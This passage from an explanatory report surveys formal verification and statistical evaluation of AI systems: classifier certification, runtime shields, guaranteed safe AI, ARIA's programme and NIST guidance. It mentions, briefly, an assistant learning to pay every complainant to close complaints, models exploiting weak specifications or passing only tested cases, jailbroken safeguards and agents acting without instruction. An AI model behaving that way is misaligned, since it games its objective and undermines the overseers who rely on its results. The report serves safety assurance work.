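Many companies place a second model, called a guardrail classifier, in front of a language model to block harmful messages. Kezins and colleagues set out to prove that such classifiers catch everything in a defined region of harm. They trained three classifiers based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and limited the study to toxicity.

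A classifier of this type converts a message into a long list of numbers, x. Its last step, the classification head, calculates z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b and turns z into a score between 0 and 1. The classifier blocks the message if the score is above a threshold. Kezins and colleagues converted 10,000 toxic texts into such lists and drew a box around them, with limits lᵢ and uᵢ for each number. The lowest value of z in the box is

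z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

If even this value is high enough for the classifier to block the message, the whole box is certified. The calculation is exact and very fast.

Verification failed for all three classifiers, with one large box or several small ones. A failure doesn't always mean that a toxic message gets through. Suppose z = 2x₁ − x₂, and two toxic texts have (x₁, x₂) values of (1, 0) and (3, 4). Both have z = 2 and a score of 0.88, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 blocks them. But the box around them also contains (1, 4), where z = −2 and the score is 0.12, below the threshold. There may be no text with those values. Kezins and colleagues tilt their boxes to fit the texts more closely, but tilted boxes have empty corners too. They also can't convert a point in the box back into a message.

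The classifier missed some of the 10,000 toxic texts, giving them scores of only 0.002 to 0.07, well below every threshold in the study. A box drawn around all 10,000 contains these texts, so the certificate for the single box could never have succeeded. Running the classifier on the texts would have been enough to discover that.

The study's other method replaces the boxes with bell curves fitted to the same lists of numbers, and calculates how much of each curve the classifier would block. At the threshold that best balances the two kinds of error, the blocked share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT. With a lower threshold, BERT reached 100%, but it also blocked 59 of 100 harmless test messages.

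These percentages describe the fitted curves, which may not match real toxic texts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the threshold was the lowest score among 100 toxic test texts. If 20% of toxic texts really scored below it, and the 100 were a fair sample, the chance that none of them did would be about 2 in 10 billion. The curves therefore probably describe the texts poorly.

Both methods cover only the classification head, which in Llama-3.1-8B has about 4,000 of the model's 8 billion parameters. Neither method proves anything about how the rest of the network converts messages into numbers, which is where an attacker's unusual wording would have its effect. Kezins and colleagues call an analysis of the whole classifier an open problem.

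### Proofs based on understanding the model

All these methods treat the network as a series of arithmetic operations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a trained network has learned, and a proof that used this knowledge might be much shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained one-layer transformers to find the largest number in a short list and proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy.

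If the input is a list of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, there are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. The most direct proof is to run the model on every input and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but the number of runs grows by a factor of 64 with each number added to the list.

The transformers had learned to attend more to larger numbers and to copy the number they attended to most. Roughly, a shorter proof checks how much more attention the larger number of each pair receives and how reliably the model copies each number, which takes thousands of checks instead of millions. The proof then assumes that the worst results of these checks occur together, so the accuracy it guarantees is lower than the true accuracy.

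Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on models trained from 151 random starting points to find the largest of four numbers. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and a more accurate account of the mechanism gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was that trained parameters deviate slightly from the exact algorithm, with no pattern that a proof could use. A proof therefore has to allow for the worst case of every deviation, and the errors add up. A large model has many more layers in which this can happen, and researchers understand only fragments of what those layers do. The bounds also apply to accuracy averaged over all lists, so they don't rule out a wrong answer on a particular list. In addition, this task has an exact definition of a correct answer.

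### Would unlimited computing be enough?

Recent progress gives some support to the view that verifying large models is mainly an engineering problem. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 problem sets. The 2026 competition had 13 programs and 30 problem sets, and a new specification language could express relations between several networks. Vibecheck, the program that came second in 2026, settled 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, so writing a good verifier may be getting much easier.

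But the networks have not grown as quickly. VGGNet-16, the largest network in the 2026 competition, comes from a 2022 problem set. The hardness theorems also make it doubtful that better engineering alone will make exact verification fast on every network.

With unlimited computing power, a program could list every prompt up to some length, every possible reply to it, and the exact probability of that reply. If the telephone company defines a leak as a reply containing a name, address or number stored under another account, the program could then find the highest leak rate for any prompt. That rate would be above zero for a model that samples from its whole vocabulary, but it might be low enough for the company to accept. For properties like this one, the main obstacle is a lack of computing power, and better verifiers would be useful.

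The complete list would do very little to show that the model is harmless. Somebody would still have to decide which replies are harmful, and for the message about 14 Mill Lane, that depends on who is reading it. The company could have a classifier judge every reply, but the proof would then be about the classifier's judgements. With better engineering, the company could prove more of the properties it can define, but it still would not know whether those properties amount to safety.

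## Can a system be proved safe if the model inside it cannot?

A language model by itself only produces text. Other software controls actions such as looking up a customer's record, sending a reply or paying out money, and that software is often simple enough to verify. If a telephone company proves that this software never fetches a record from an account other than the one logged in, its AI assistant can't copy another customer's details from the database, whatever the model writes. The model could still make up a phone number that happens to be real, or repeat one from its training data.

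### A limit on refunds

Suppose the company lets the assistant pay refunds of at most £100. The model has no access to the bank. It writes a request with an amount x and an account number, and a short program forwards the request to the bank only if x ≤ 100. Engineers call such a program a runtime shield. It checks every action while the system runs and blocks those that break a formal rule.

The proof is short. Only one instruction in the program contacts the bank, and the program reaches it only when x ≤ 100, so no payment exceeds £100. This worst-case guarantee requires no assumptions about the model, so it holds against the man with the script and after the supplier replaces the model.

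But the assistant could still pay the same caller £100 fifty times. To prevent this, the company can set a daily limit instead. The program records the total T that a customer has received that day, pays x only if

T + x ≤ 100

and then adds x to T. T starts at zero, every payment leaves it at 100 or less, and a refusal leaves it unchanged, so it never exceeds 100.

That argument is correct, but the program has at least two faults. The first is in the specification, which limits the recorded total instead of the money paid. A request for −£500 passes the check and lowers T to −500, and if the bank ignores negative payments, the customer can then collect £600. The second is in the mathematical model of the program, in which requests arrive one at a time. If T is 60 when two requests for £40 arrive together, two copies of the program may both read 60 and both pay, which brings the customer's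 total to £140.

The company can repair both faults and prove a better claim, but the new proof still depends on things outside the program.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The program never tells the bank to pay a customer more than £100 in a day | Proof, for every request the model could write |
| The bank reads the amount in pounds and pays it once | Assumption about the bank |
| No other software can pay out money | Assumption about the company's systems |
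| The account number belongs to the customer | None, because the rule doesn't mention it |
| The customer is entitled to the refund | None, for the same reason |

An impostor can therefore collect £100 a day from every customer account he gets into. With 200,000 customers, the rule allows losses of £20 million a day. A limit of £5,000 a day across all accounts is just as easy to prove, and it would cap the refunds a malfunctioning model could pay out. A program that refused every request would satisfy both limits, so the company still has to test whether customers get the refunds they are owed.

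Developers can also build a shield into the step that chooses the next token. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) describes layers that give zero probability to any output that would break a constraint, such as the grammar of a programming language. Such a layer can guarantee that every refund request has the right format, but not that the amount is correct.

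### A small network with the final say

Checking a refund takes one comparison, but checking a robot's movements many times a second can be slow. The shield also has to replace each unsafe movement with a safe one, and the replacement may be a poor choice for the task. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) try to reduce both problems by working out in advance where the robot needs no shield.

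The robot's software has two parts. A large controller, usually built on a pretrained model, summarises a camera image and an instruction about where to go in 12 to 128 numbers between −1 and 1. A small safety module uses these numbers and readings from simple sensors, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle in 11 directions, to choose the movement. The safety module is a network with only two layers of 32 units, so existing verifiers can analyse it.

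A typical rule is that the robot must not drive forward when an obstacle is close ahead. The safety module has to enforce this rule for every possible output of the controller, so the robot can't break it even if the controller completely misreads the image.

Training alone doesn't make the module obey all the rules for every input, so a verifier searches for regions of the input space in which it does. In these certified regions, the robot carries out the module's choice directly. Elsewhere, a shield checks the choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. The search took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes per task in simulation, and the developer has to run it only once, before deployment.

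| Simulated task | Share of inputs certified | Success without and with the shield | Rule violations without and with the shield | Movements replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-dimensional arena | 99.4% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 73.1%, 71.3% | 1.3%, 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, off-the-shelf controller | 91.2% | 80.1%, 68.2% | 2.7%, 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 89.6%, 87.2% | 1.6%, 0% | 0.74% |

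Corsi and colleagues call the loss of performance small, which is true in three of the four rows. With the off-the-shelf controller, replacing about one movement in a hundred reduced the success rate by 12 percentage points.

The indoor system also ran on a real robot, which had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield and collided in 27.8% of runs without it. The robot reached its goal equally often either way. By the zero-failure formula, 18 collision-free runs alone would only rule out collision rates above about 15%.

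The certificate is itself a probabilistic guarantee. In the simulations, the verifier was meant to ensure, with 99.99% confidence, that violations make up at most 0.5% of the certified region. That percentage is a share of the region's volume, but a robot may spend most of its time in a small part of the region. Corsi and colleagues' bound on the violation rate allows for this by multiplying the volume of violations by the robot's highest concentration in any one place. For the custom indoor controller, the bound exceeds 100%, and so is meaningless, if the robot is anywhere more than about 250 times as concentrated as it would be if it visited all inputs equally. The module is smaller than an ACAS Xu network, so a sound verifier might be able to certify some regions without this uncertainty.

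The rules must also concern something the simple sensors measure. A laser scanner may not register a glass door, and the proof covers only the scanner's readings. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a robot that should not put a glass near the edge of a table. To obey that rule, the robot has to recognise the glass, which only the unverified controller could do.

### Software that arrives with a proof

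A model can also write software together with a proof that the software meets its specification. It writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from fixed rules. The customer doesn't have to trust the model, because the checker rejects any faulty proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) says that finding a proof can be very hard, but that a checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code.

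Google DeepMind's AlphaProof works this way in mathematics. As Chiatti and colleagues point out, the system can't explain why its neural network proposes a particular step, but Lean still guarantees that the finished proof is correct.

If a model writes the telephone company's refund program, the company runs the program without the model, so the proof applies to the code in service. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk by the physicist Max Tegmark, describes a toy example that starts from a network trained to add. An automated tool extracted the network's algorithm and wrote it in Python. The researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those not in the training data. Code like this could replace the network, but nobody knows a short algorithm for answering a customer's complaint.

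### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend such guarantees from software to its effects on the world. Their proposal, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

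Proving the refund limit requires almost no world model because the limit concerns only what the program sends to the bank. Proving that no refund goes to an impostor does require one, because that depends on who is calling and who owns the account. The world model can list everything people might do, for example by allowing a caller to send any message at any time, instead of predicting what they will do. The verifier must then prove the specification for every possibility.

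The AI system can remain a black box. For a self-driving car, the specification would be a ranked set of driving rules, and the world model would describe the roads, weather and other drivers the car may meet. A monitor would check during the journey whether the world model's assumptions still held. If they didn't, a backup system would take over and follow a smaller set of essential rules.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. World models range from none, through black-box simulators and models audited by experts, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. The highest level uses specifications that hold in every possible world. Verifiers are ranked from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and strong guarantees start at level 8, where the evaluator knows how much of the input space the search has not covered. The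 definition of "guaranteed" is loose enough to include an estimated bound that is sure to become correct only as computing time grows without limit.

They justify the extra work by pointing to the limits of testing, particularly against attackers. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

In 2023, Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued more broadly that proof is the only dependable way to control machines more intelligent than people, because no AI, however intelligent, can do what is mathematically impossible. They would start with hardware, using sensors, memory and processors that reveal any tampering and come with proofs based on physics. Engineers would combine these components into larger systems whose proofs build on those of the parts. The first products could be simple, such as AI chips that work only in a permitted place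 or stop working after a set time.

### Objections and replies

Critics object that nobody can model the physical world accurately enough. DNA synthesisers, which make DNA to order, are a good test case. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building ones that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If those pathogens are on a fixed list, the rule resembles the refund limit, and a proof is plausible. But a rule against every harmful sequence would require predicting what a new virus does in a human body. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

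Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe in the model stays safe for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an error rate ε of one in a million and 50,000 steps a day, this gives 95% for one day but only 22% for 30 days. Establishing that ε also takes about 3 million error-free observations.

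They also argue that an AI capable of threatening humanity would have to predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But an attacker needs to predict the result of only one plan, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the attacker might try. Finally, they reply that any approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that with a world model these are at least written down. This is an advantage, because an auditor can examine written assumptions and a monitor can check some of them. Road tests also assume that future traffic will resemble the traffic during the tests, but they don't need a model of it.

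Another objection is that a proof shows only that a system meets its specification, and harm has no complete formal definition. A capable system can make this problem worse by searching for gaps in the definition. If the telephone company rewards its assistant for closing complaints quickly, the assistant may learn to give £100 to everyone who complains, which breaks no rule about refunds.

Proponents answer that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do, and that safety can be easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. Nobody can write down exactly what counts as a pedestrian in a camera image, but "the car does not hit anything" is fairly precise. Engineers can also choose a rule that is stricter than necessary, such as forbidding all refunds. These replies work well for physical limits and sums of money, but less well for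 a chatbot's advice, where Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is hard to define.

Even if the proof is correct, a buyer may not know whether it describes the machine she is using. The machine may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor, and a model she reaches over the internet could be a different one. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys, so that it can no longer pass as the original. The buyer would still have to trust whoever made and inspected that hardware.

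*Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes verified software but argues that it can't replace other safety work, and that anyone who built only verified tools instead of general AI would lose to competitors. Dalrymple and colleagues believe that systems with safety guarantees could remain competitive, partly because their approach doesn't restrict how developers build the AI itself. In his talk, Tegmark proposes a law banning highly capable AI that lacks quantitative safety bounds, and compares it to the rules for selling medicines. Such a law would remove the competitive disadvantage of safety requirements only where it applied.

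### ARIA's change of plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on these ideas since mid-2024 through its *Safeguarded AI* programme. Dalrymple was the programme's first director, and its web page lists a budget of £59 million. The original aim was to show that advanced AI could be useful in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

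The programme has since changed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) explains that the agency abandoned a plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because Dalrymple had come to expect ordinary commercial models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for writing and checking proofs, and later cancelled a planned round of funding for applications in physical systems. Ammann, the new director, adds in her revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

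The applications now focus on cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay from ARIA, describes eight-week sprints that let teams adjust their goals as the technology improves. The programme is due to end in late 2027. The projects are meant to test whether AI can help produce proofs for industrial-quality software and hardware.

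ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and the need for quick results, not to the critics. But the new focus avoids much of the objection about world models, because a programming language, unlike the human body, has exact rules. There is good evidence that verified software can resist attack. Ammann says that in an earlier US military research programme, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system) withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

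### What cheaper proofs would change

Such successes have remained rare partly because the work needed for a proof grows quickly with the size of the system. AI could reduce that work. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line scientific software package by itself, a job that would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. That test measured programming, however, and she gives no figures for how much AI reduces the work of verifying a production system.

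Proof is a promising task for AI because the checker provides reliable feedback. A model can pass tests with code that works only on the tested cases, as some incomplete repairs did in SWE-bench Pro. In ARIA's interview, Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is much harder to fool because it requires correctness in every case. But a model can still exploit a weak specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, it is easy to prove that a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

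The same problem arises when AI translates an ordinary sentence into a formal one. Dalrymple and colleagues outline a training method in which a system accepts its own translation of a mathematical statement if it can prove the translation and use it as mathematicians use the original. This would catch many bad translations. But a statement slightly weaker than the intended one may also be provable and useful, so someone still has to compare the translation with the original.

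Ammann expects that, as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend more and more on the specifications and assumptions, so people will need to examine them with particular care. ARIA is therefore also funding tools that search for hidden assumptions and counterexamples. One of her open questions is how an outsider can know that a proof is about the system in use.

Some critics suspect that AI help with writing world models will come too late, because an AI able to write them might already be dangerous. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge this risk. Dalrymple and colleagues propose training a system that deals only with mathematics, computer science and a proof checker, and so learns little about the outside world. This may be a safe way to automate the verifier, but the system would know too little to write a world model.

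A capable model could help the telephone company prove, with little effort, that the refund limit holds for thousands of simultaneous requests. The company could also use the model to identify issues such as the negative payment, or whether a couple with a joint account should get one daily limit or two. The company would still have to decide how to handle them, and to find out whether the account number in a request belongs to the customer.

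## What does NIST's guidance ask evaluators to show?

The telephone company can prove that its refund program keeps to a daily limit, but it needs another way to judge the rest of the supplier's evidence. A US company would probably turn to NIST, whose AI Risk Management Framework is a general guide to finding, measuring and reducing the risks of AI systems. NIST notes that the framework calls for a methodology for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), and since 2025 the agency has been drafting documents that could help supply one.

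All of this guidance is voluntary. Companies can ignore it without penalty, and NIST doesn't inspect their tests. But contracts can make voluntary guidance binding. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a legal commentary on another NIST draft, gives the example of SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, which procurement rules require US government contractors to implement. The telephone company could likewise write one of the AI documents into its own contract.

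Four of these documents matter most here, and none is known to be final.

| Document | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| TEVV zero draft | General framework for assessing AI systems | Outline of July 2025, still the only version listed in July 2026 |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks for language models | First public draft, January 2026; comments closed in March |
| NIST AI 200-2 | TEVV-Athlon, a method for designing assessments | First public draft, August 2026; comments closed on 6 October |
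| NIST SP 2400-801 | How much AI increases what people can do | First public draft, November 2026; comments open until 22 February 2027 |

### What a report should contain

In its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025), NIST expects that some characteristics of systems based on language models are "likely impossible to ascertain with complete certainty", so evaluators will often have to rely on probabilistic findings.

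The main reason is complexity. A large model is hard to analyse, and its training data may be unavailable or too extensive to review. Engineers usually test each part of a complicated system and then the connections between the parts. This is difficult with an AI model because its behaviour is too unpredictable for them to work out how it will affect the software built on top of it. A system that did well in a test may also work differently once customers and staff use it. Testing every combination of features quickly becomes impractical, since an assistant with 20 features that can each be on or off has about a million configurations.

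Knowledge of the system is also divided between companies. The telephone company knows its customers but not the model, and the developer that understands the model may not know how the telephone company uses it.

NIST writes that formal verification of large models is "not generally achievable" because of this same complexity. It doesn't discuss the hardness theorems or the size of the networks that verifiers can handle. Its statement doesn't rule out proofs about small networks or about the software around a large model.

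Evaluators can rarely be certain, so NIST focuses on what they should tell their readers. It wants them to explain their methods in more detail than is usual in other fields. The supplier could meet these demands for its 2,000 trial conversations as follows.

| What NIST wants readers to learn | What the supplier could write |
|---|---|
| What the evaluators could and could not measure | Our program looked for stored names, addresses and numbers. It cannot recognise a revealing remark about the neighbours. |
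| How accurate, general and uncertain the results are | At most 0.15% of conversations leak, with 95% confidence, if customers write as our staff did. |
| Which circumstances affected the results | The filters were on, and nobody tried to trick the assistant. |
| Why the evaluators made their choices | We mostly tested billing questions because they are the most common. |
| How the results' relevance may change over time | The results apply to the version of 3 March and to the present mix of customers. |

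The last row reflects NIST's view that evaluation results are time-bound and that some systems need continuous or regular re-evaluation. A buyer would learn much more from a supplier that filled in every row honestly than from a brochure that states only "no leaks in 2,000 conversations", although the supplier's evidence would look weaker.

NIST also accepts less exact kinds of evidence. To assess user satisfaction, evaluators could automatically measure parts of it, such as the time to an answer, or they could survey users. The automatic measure is easier to repeat but may miss what users care about. For some heavily debated objectives, including some that concern ethical behaviour, NIST doubts that any TEVV method will ever be fully adequate.

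The planned standard would include an appendix listing common methods with their inputs, outputs, strengths and weaknesses. It would not prescribe methods, because NIST believes the field is changing too fast.

Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts over 2 million public AI models, commented that AI evaluation is not limited to TEVV and also includes methods such as benchmarking, exploratory testing and studies of real-world impact. The disagreement is partly about wording, since NIST's broad definition of evaluation can cover any of these. But exploratory testing fits poorly with NIST's strict definition of testing, because people choose what to try next based on what they have just seen. It is also a good way to find the one unusual request that makes an assistant leak information.

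NIST took comments on the outline until September 2025 and planned to propose a full text next. Its project page, which NIST updated on 30 July 2026, still listed only the outline. The pilot project's other document, on public documentation of models and datasets, had reached a full public draft that month. NIST intends both documents for the ISO and IEC standards process.

### Designing an assessment

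The TEVV-Athlon framework is a method for working out which tests an organisation needs. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists its four stages:

1. Articulate and organize: the organisation states its objectives and plans the evaluation around them.
2. Define and construct: it decides what to measure and how.
3. Apply and measure: it carries out the measurements.
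4. Synthesize and interrogate: it interprets the results to support a decision.

The finished assessment, which NIST also calls a TEVV-Athlon, consists of events and tools that produce data on "blocks" related to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. NIST's draft illustrates the method with a complete example. For the telephone company, one concept might be privacy, with separate blocks for leaks to ordinary customers and leaks to impostors. The events could be the 2,000 trial conversations, a week of attacks by hired testers, and a trial with real customers. The tools might include the leak-checking program and a customer survey.

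If the trial conversations produce no leaks but the hired testers extract three addresses, averaging the two results would be meaningless because they measure different things. In the last stage, the company has to decide what each result implies for the launch.

According to Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, NIST also warns about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure can stop being a good one once people make it their target. A supplier that knows the trial conversations in advance can adjust its assistant until the assistant passes all of them, and the results would then be poor evidence of how it handles any other conversation. NIST recommends combining several approaches, including tests in real use.

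Marks expects growing pressure to standardise the process, and argues that the aim should not be to show that a system has "passed TEVV". He would ask what the evaluators wanted to learn, why they chose their measurements, what assumptions they made and what they didn't test. These questions resemble the reporting demands in the 2025 outline, and a buyer can ask them without training in statistics.

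Marks regards the framework's flexibility as part of its value, but that flexibility makes it harder for buyers to compare suppliers. Two suppliers can each complete all four stages with different objectives and events, and one of them may have left out attackers altogether.

### Running a benchmark

NIST AI 800-2 is more specific because it covers only one kind of evaluation, in which a program runs a benchmark and marks the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft, describes three groups of practices: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST AI 800-3, the report by Keller and colleagues, covers the calculations. The practices draw on what NIST's centre for frontier AI, then called CAISI, learned from testing models with US developers.

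Several of them reappear in more detail in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network links government bodies from the European Union and nine countries, including the United States. It wrote the document for independent evaluators and was still citing the first public draft of AI 800-2 in July 2026.

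The guidance's most important statistical advice is about capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings to bring out the abilities being measured. Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts on the same 100 questions, and the model's true accuracy is 80% with each prompt, so each score has a standard error of 4 points. If the ten scores varied independently, the best would be about 86% on average, just by luck. The real exaggeration would be smaller, because the model tends to miss the same hard questions whichever prompt is used, but reporting only the best score would still be misleading.

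The network therefore recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets: a handful for first experiments, about 70–80% for adjusting the prompts, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. This removes the bias but makes the score less precise. On the telephone company's 500-question benchmark, the final set would contain 100 to 150 questions, and the 95% interval would widen from ±3.5 points to between ±6.4 and ±7.8. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and with a large benchmark the evaluator can keep far more questions for the final test.

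Another practice concerns language models that mark answers. Evaluators should compare the marks with human judgements on a representative sample, and the network suggests prediction-powered inference as one way to use that sample. In its simplest form, the estimate is

judge's average on all answers + average of (human mark − judge's mark) on the sample

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of 10,000 independent answers. Experts mark 400 of them and find that the judge wrongly accepted 28 and wrongly rejected 8, so its acceptance rate on those answers was 5 points too high. Subtracting this error gives a corrected estimate of 85%, with an interval of about ±3.0 points. Using only the 400 expert marks would widen the interval to ±3.5 points. Using only the judge's marks would narrow it to ±0.6 points but leave it centered on the uncorrected 90%.

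The network also asks for records that would let someone else repeat the test: the model version, the company that served it, the settings, the evaluation code, and full logs of questions and answers. The serving company matters because some companies compress models to save memory, which can change how a model performs. To catch such problems, evaluators should compare a few early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. This check is sensible, but it could introduce bias, because an evaluator who looks for errors only when the results disagree with the developer's will tend to miss errors that make them agree.

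In their comment on AI 800-2, Princeton University researchers objected to evaluations based on a single run. The network recommends running each question several times to measure how much the results vary. For agents, where the problem is more serious, it refers evaluators to the Princeton team's study and other work.

The network's advice leaves out attacks on a model's safeguards and "propensity" evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A leak rate is a propensity, so the document doesn't cover the telephone company's ordinary leaks or the man with the script. The advice also leaves out how to interpret results, and the network considers it an open question which practices an evaluator with little money should put first. CAISI expected to write guidelines for other types of evaluation later.

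### Tests on secret data

NIST has also begun to run tests itself. In July 2026, it launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data their developers have never seen. According to NIST's road map (2026), organisations can take part by supplying either a model or a dataset with a task. NIST runs the test in a closed environment to keep the questions out of training data, and publishes each score with a measure of its uncertainty.

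The programme began with three tests and results from a single model. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme would first focus on models that handle both images and text. NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually, but it hasn't set dates for the four phases of growth.

A company that supplies its own data learns how leading models perform on its task, which is more useful than a score on a general benchmark. If AITE accepted the telephone company's past conversations, for example, the questions would come from real customers. But the test would still cover only the models, not the database lookup and filters that the company uses. A developer could also gradually fit its model to questions it has never seen by submitting repeated versions and keeping the best.

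### Measuring uplift under a new name

On 24 November 2026, NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, a call for comments on a draft about measuring uplift. The international network defines an uplift study as one in which researchers measure whether AI improves people's ability to carry out a task, compared with what they could do otherwise, for example with an internet search.

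Such a study measures how much a model helps the people who use it, which a benchmark of the model alone cannot show. In the randomised study of medical advice, for example, the language models scored highly on their own but produced no measurable uplift for the participants who consulted them. The result also depends on the comparison, since a model that helps people who have no other source of information may add nothing for those with a search engine.

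These studies are expensive because each result requires a separate participant. Suppose 10% of people can complete a task without AI and 20% can with it. Researchers need about 200 people in each group, by the usual formula, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If AI raises the success rate from 5% to 10%, they need about 430 in each group.

The "SI" in the draft's title stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. By October 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had accordingly changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name it uses in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). That document contains ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents take significant actions that nobody instructed.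 The practices include validating monitoring and verifying containment before letting agents resume work.

The centre's position has become less secure. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says that the centre has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. By August, it had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that the government could alter or suppress findings, while others believe that closer ties could bring the centre more money and attention. The centre was still producing guidance, as the uplift draft came out two weeks after the article. But without reports on particular models, outsiders have fewer examples of how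 the centre applies its advice.

### Evidence without a pass mark

The drafts set no general failure rate, sample size or confidence level for AI systems. In an undated draft on AI measurement, NIST says it does not believe any single metric or method could measure all of AI, and that it could not address every application individually even with great effort. It prefers to do basic research on measurement and to develop evaluations where the need is greatest.

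This is a good argument against using one threshold for everything. A leak in one conversation in 10,000 might be tolerable for restaurant bookings but not for medical records. The argument doesn't rule out thresholds for narrow uses, such as the rate at which customer-service assistants reveal stored personal data. The Associated Press contrasts AI with cars, for which US government researchers run crash tests and set national safety standards. Crash tests also cover only a few kinds of accident, but the standards are still useful.

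Because NIST's guidance sets no threshold, following it can improve the evidence but cannot establish whether there is enough. Suppose one supplier runs 20 trial conversations and another runs 2,000, both without a leak. If both follow NIST's advice on reporting, the first has to state an upper limit on the leak rate of about 14%, and the second 0.15%. The buyer can then see which result is stronger, which she could not do if both suppliers had only claimed that their assistants were "tested and verified". But both have followed the guidance equally well, and neither has learned from it whether 0.15% is low enough.

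Somebody else therefore has to set the limit, but a supplier that chooses its own after seeing the results can always pass. The international network regards preregistration as best practice, meaning that evaluators fix and document their plan before collecting any data. A buyer could insist that the plan include the limit.

Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Richards (2025) praised NIST's drafting process in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV* because it could lead to voluntary standards based on industry expertise. Voluntary standards can change quickly as methods improve, but companies with weak evidence have the most reason to ignore them.

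The telephone company can set its own limit on leaks without waiting for NIST. A clause that required the supplier only to "follow NIST AI 800-2" would set no limit, and would refer to a draft about benchmarks. The company could instead require a test that puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the leak rate at no more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. The test would use conversations drawn at random from the company's own traffic, judged by a checker that people have validated, and would be repeated after every update. NIST's advice would help both sides agree on how to run and report the test. They would also have to agree on who pays for it, because meeting the limit would take about 30,000 conversations without a leak.

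## How do ISO and IEC standards treat statistical and formal evidence?

NIST plans to hand its TEVV draft to ISO and IEC, whose standards buyers in many countries cite in contracts. They already have several documents on testing and verifying AI systems, some finished and some in progress. If the telephone company's supplier advertises an "ISO-certified" assistant, the company has to find out which document the supplier means, because some cover proofs about neural networks, some cover statistical tests, and others cover only how the supplier runs its business.

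### From a NIST draft to an international standard

ISO and IEC develop AI standards in a joint subcommittee called SC 42, whose members are countries. The United States takes part through INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector. NIST will submit its finished draft to INCITS/AI, which decides whether to propose it to SC 42 as a new project. If the member countries accept the project, their experts revise the text and the countries vote on the result.

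| Stage | Who decides | What NIST controls |
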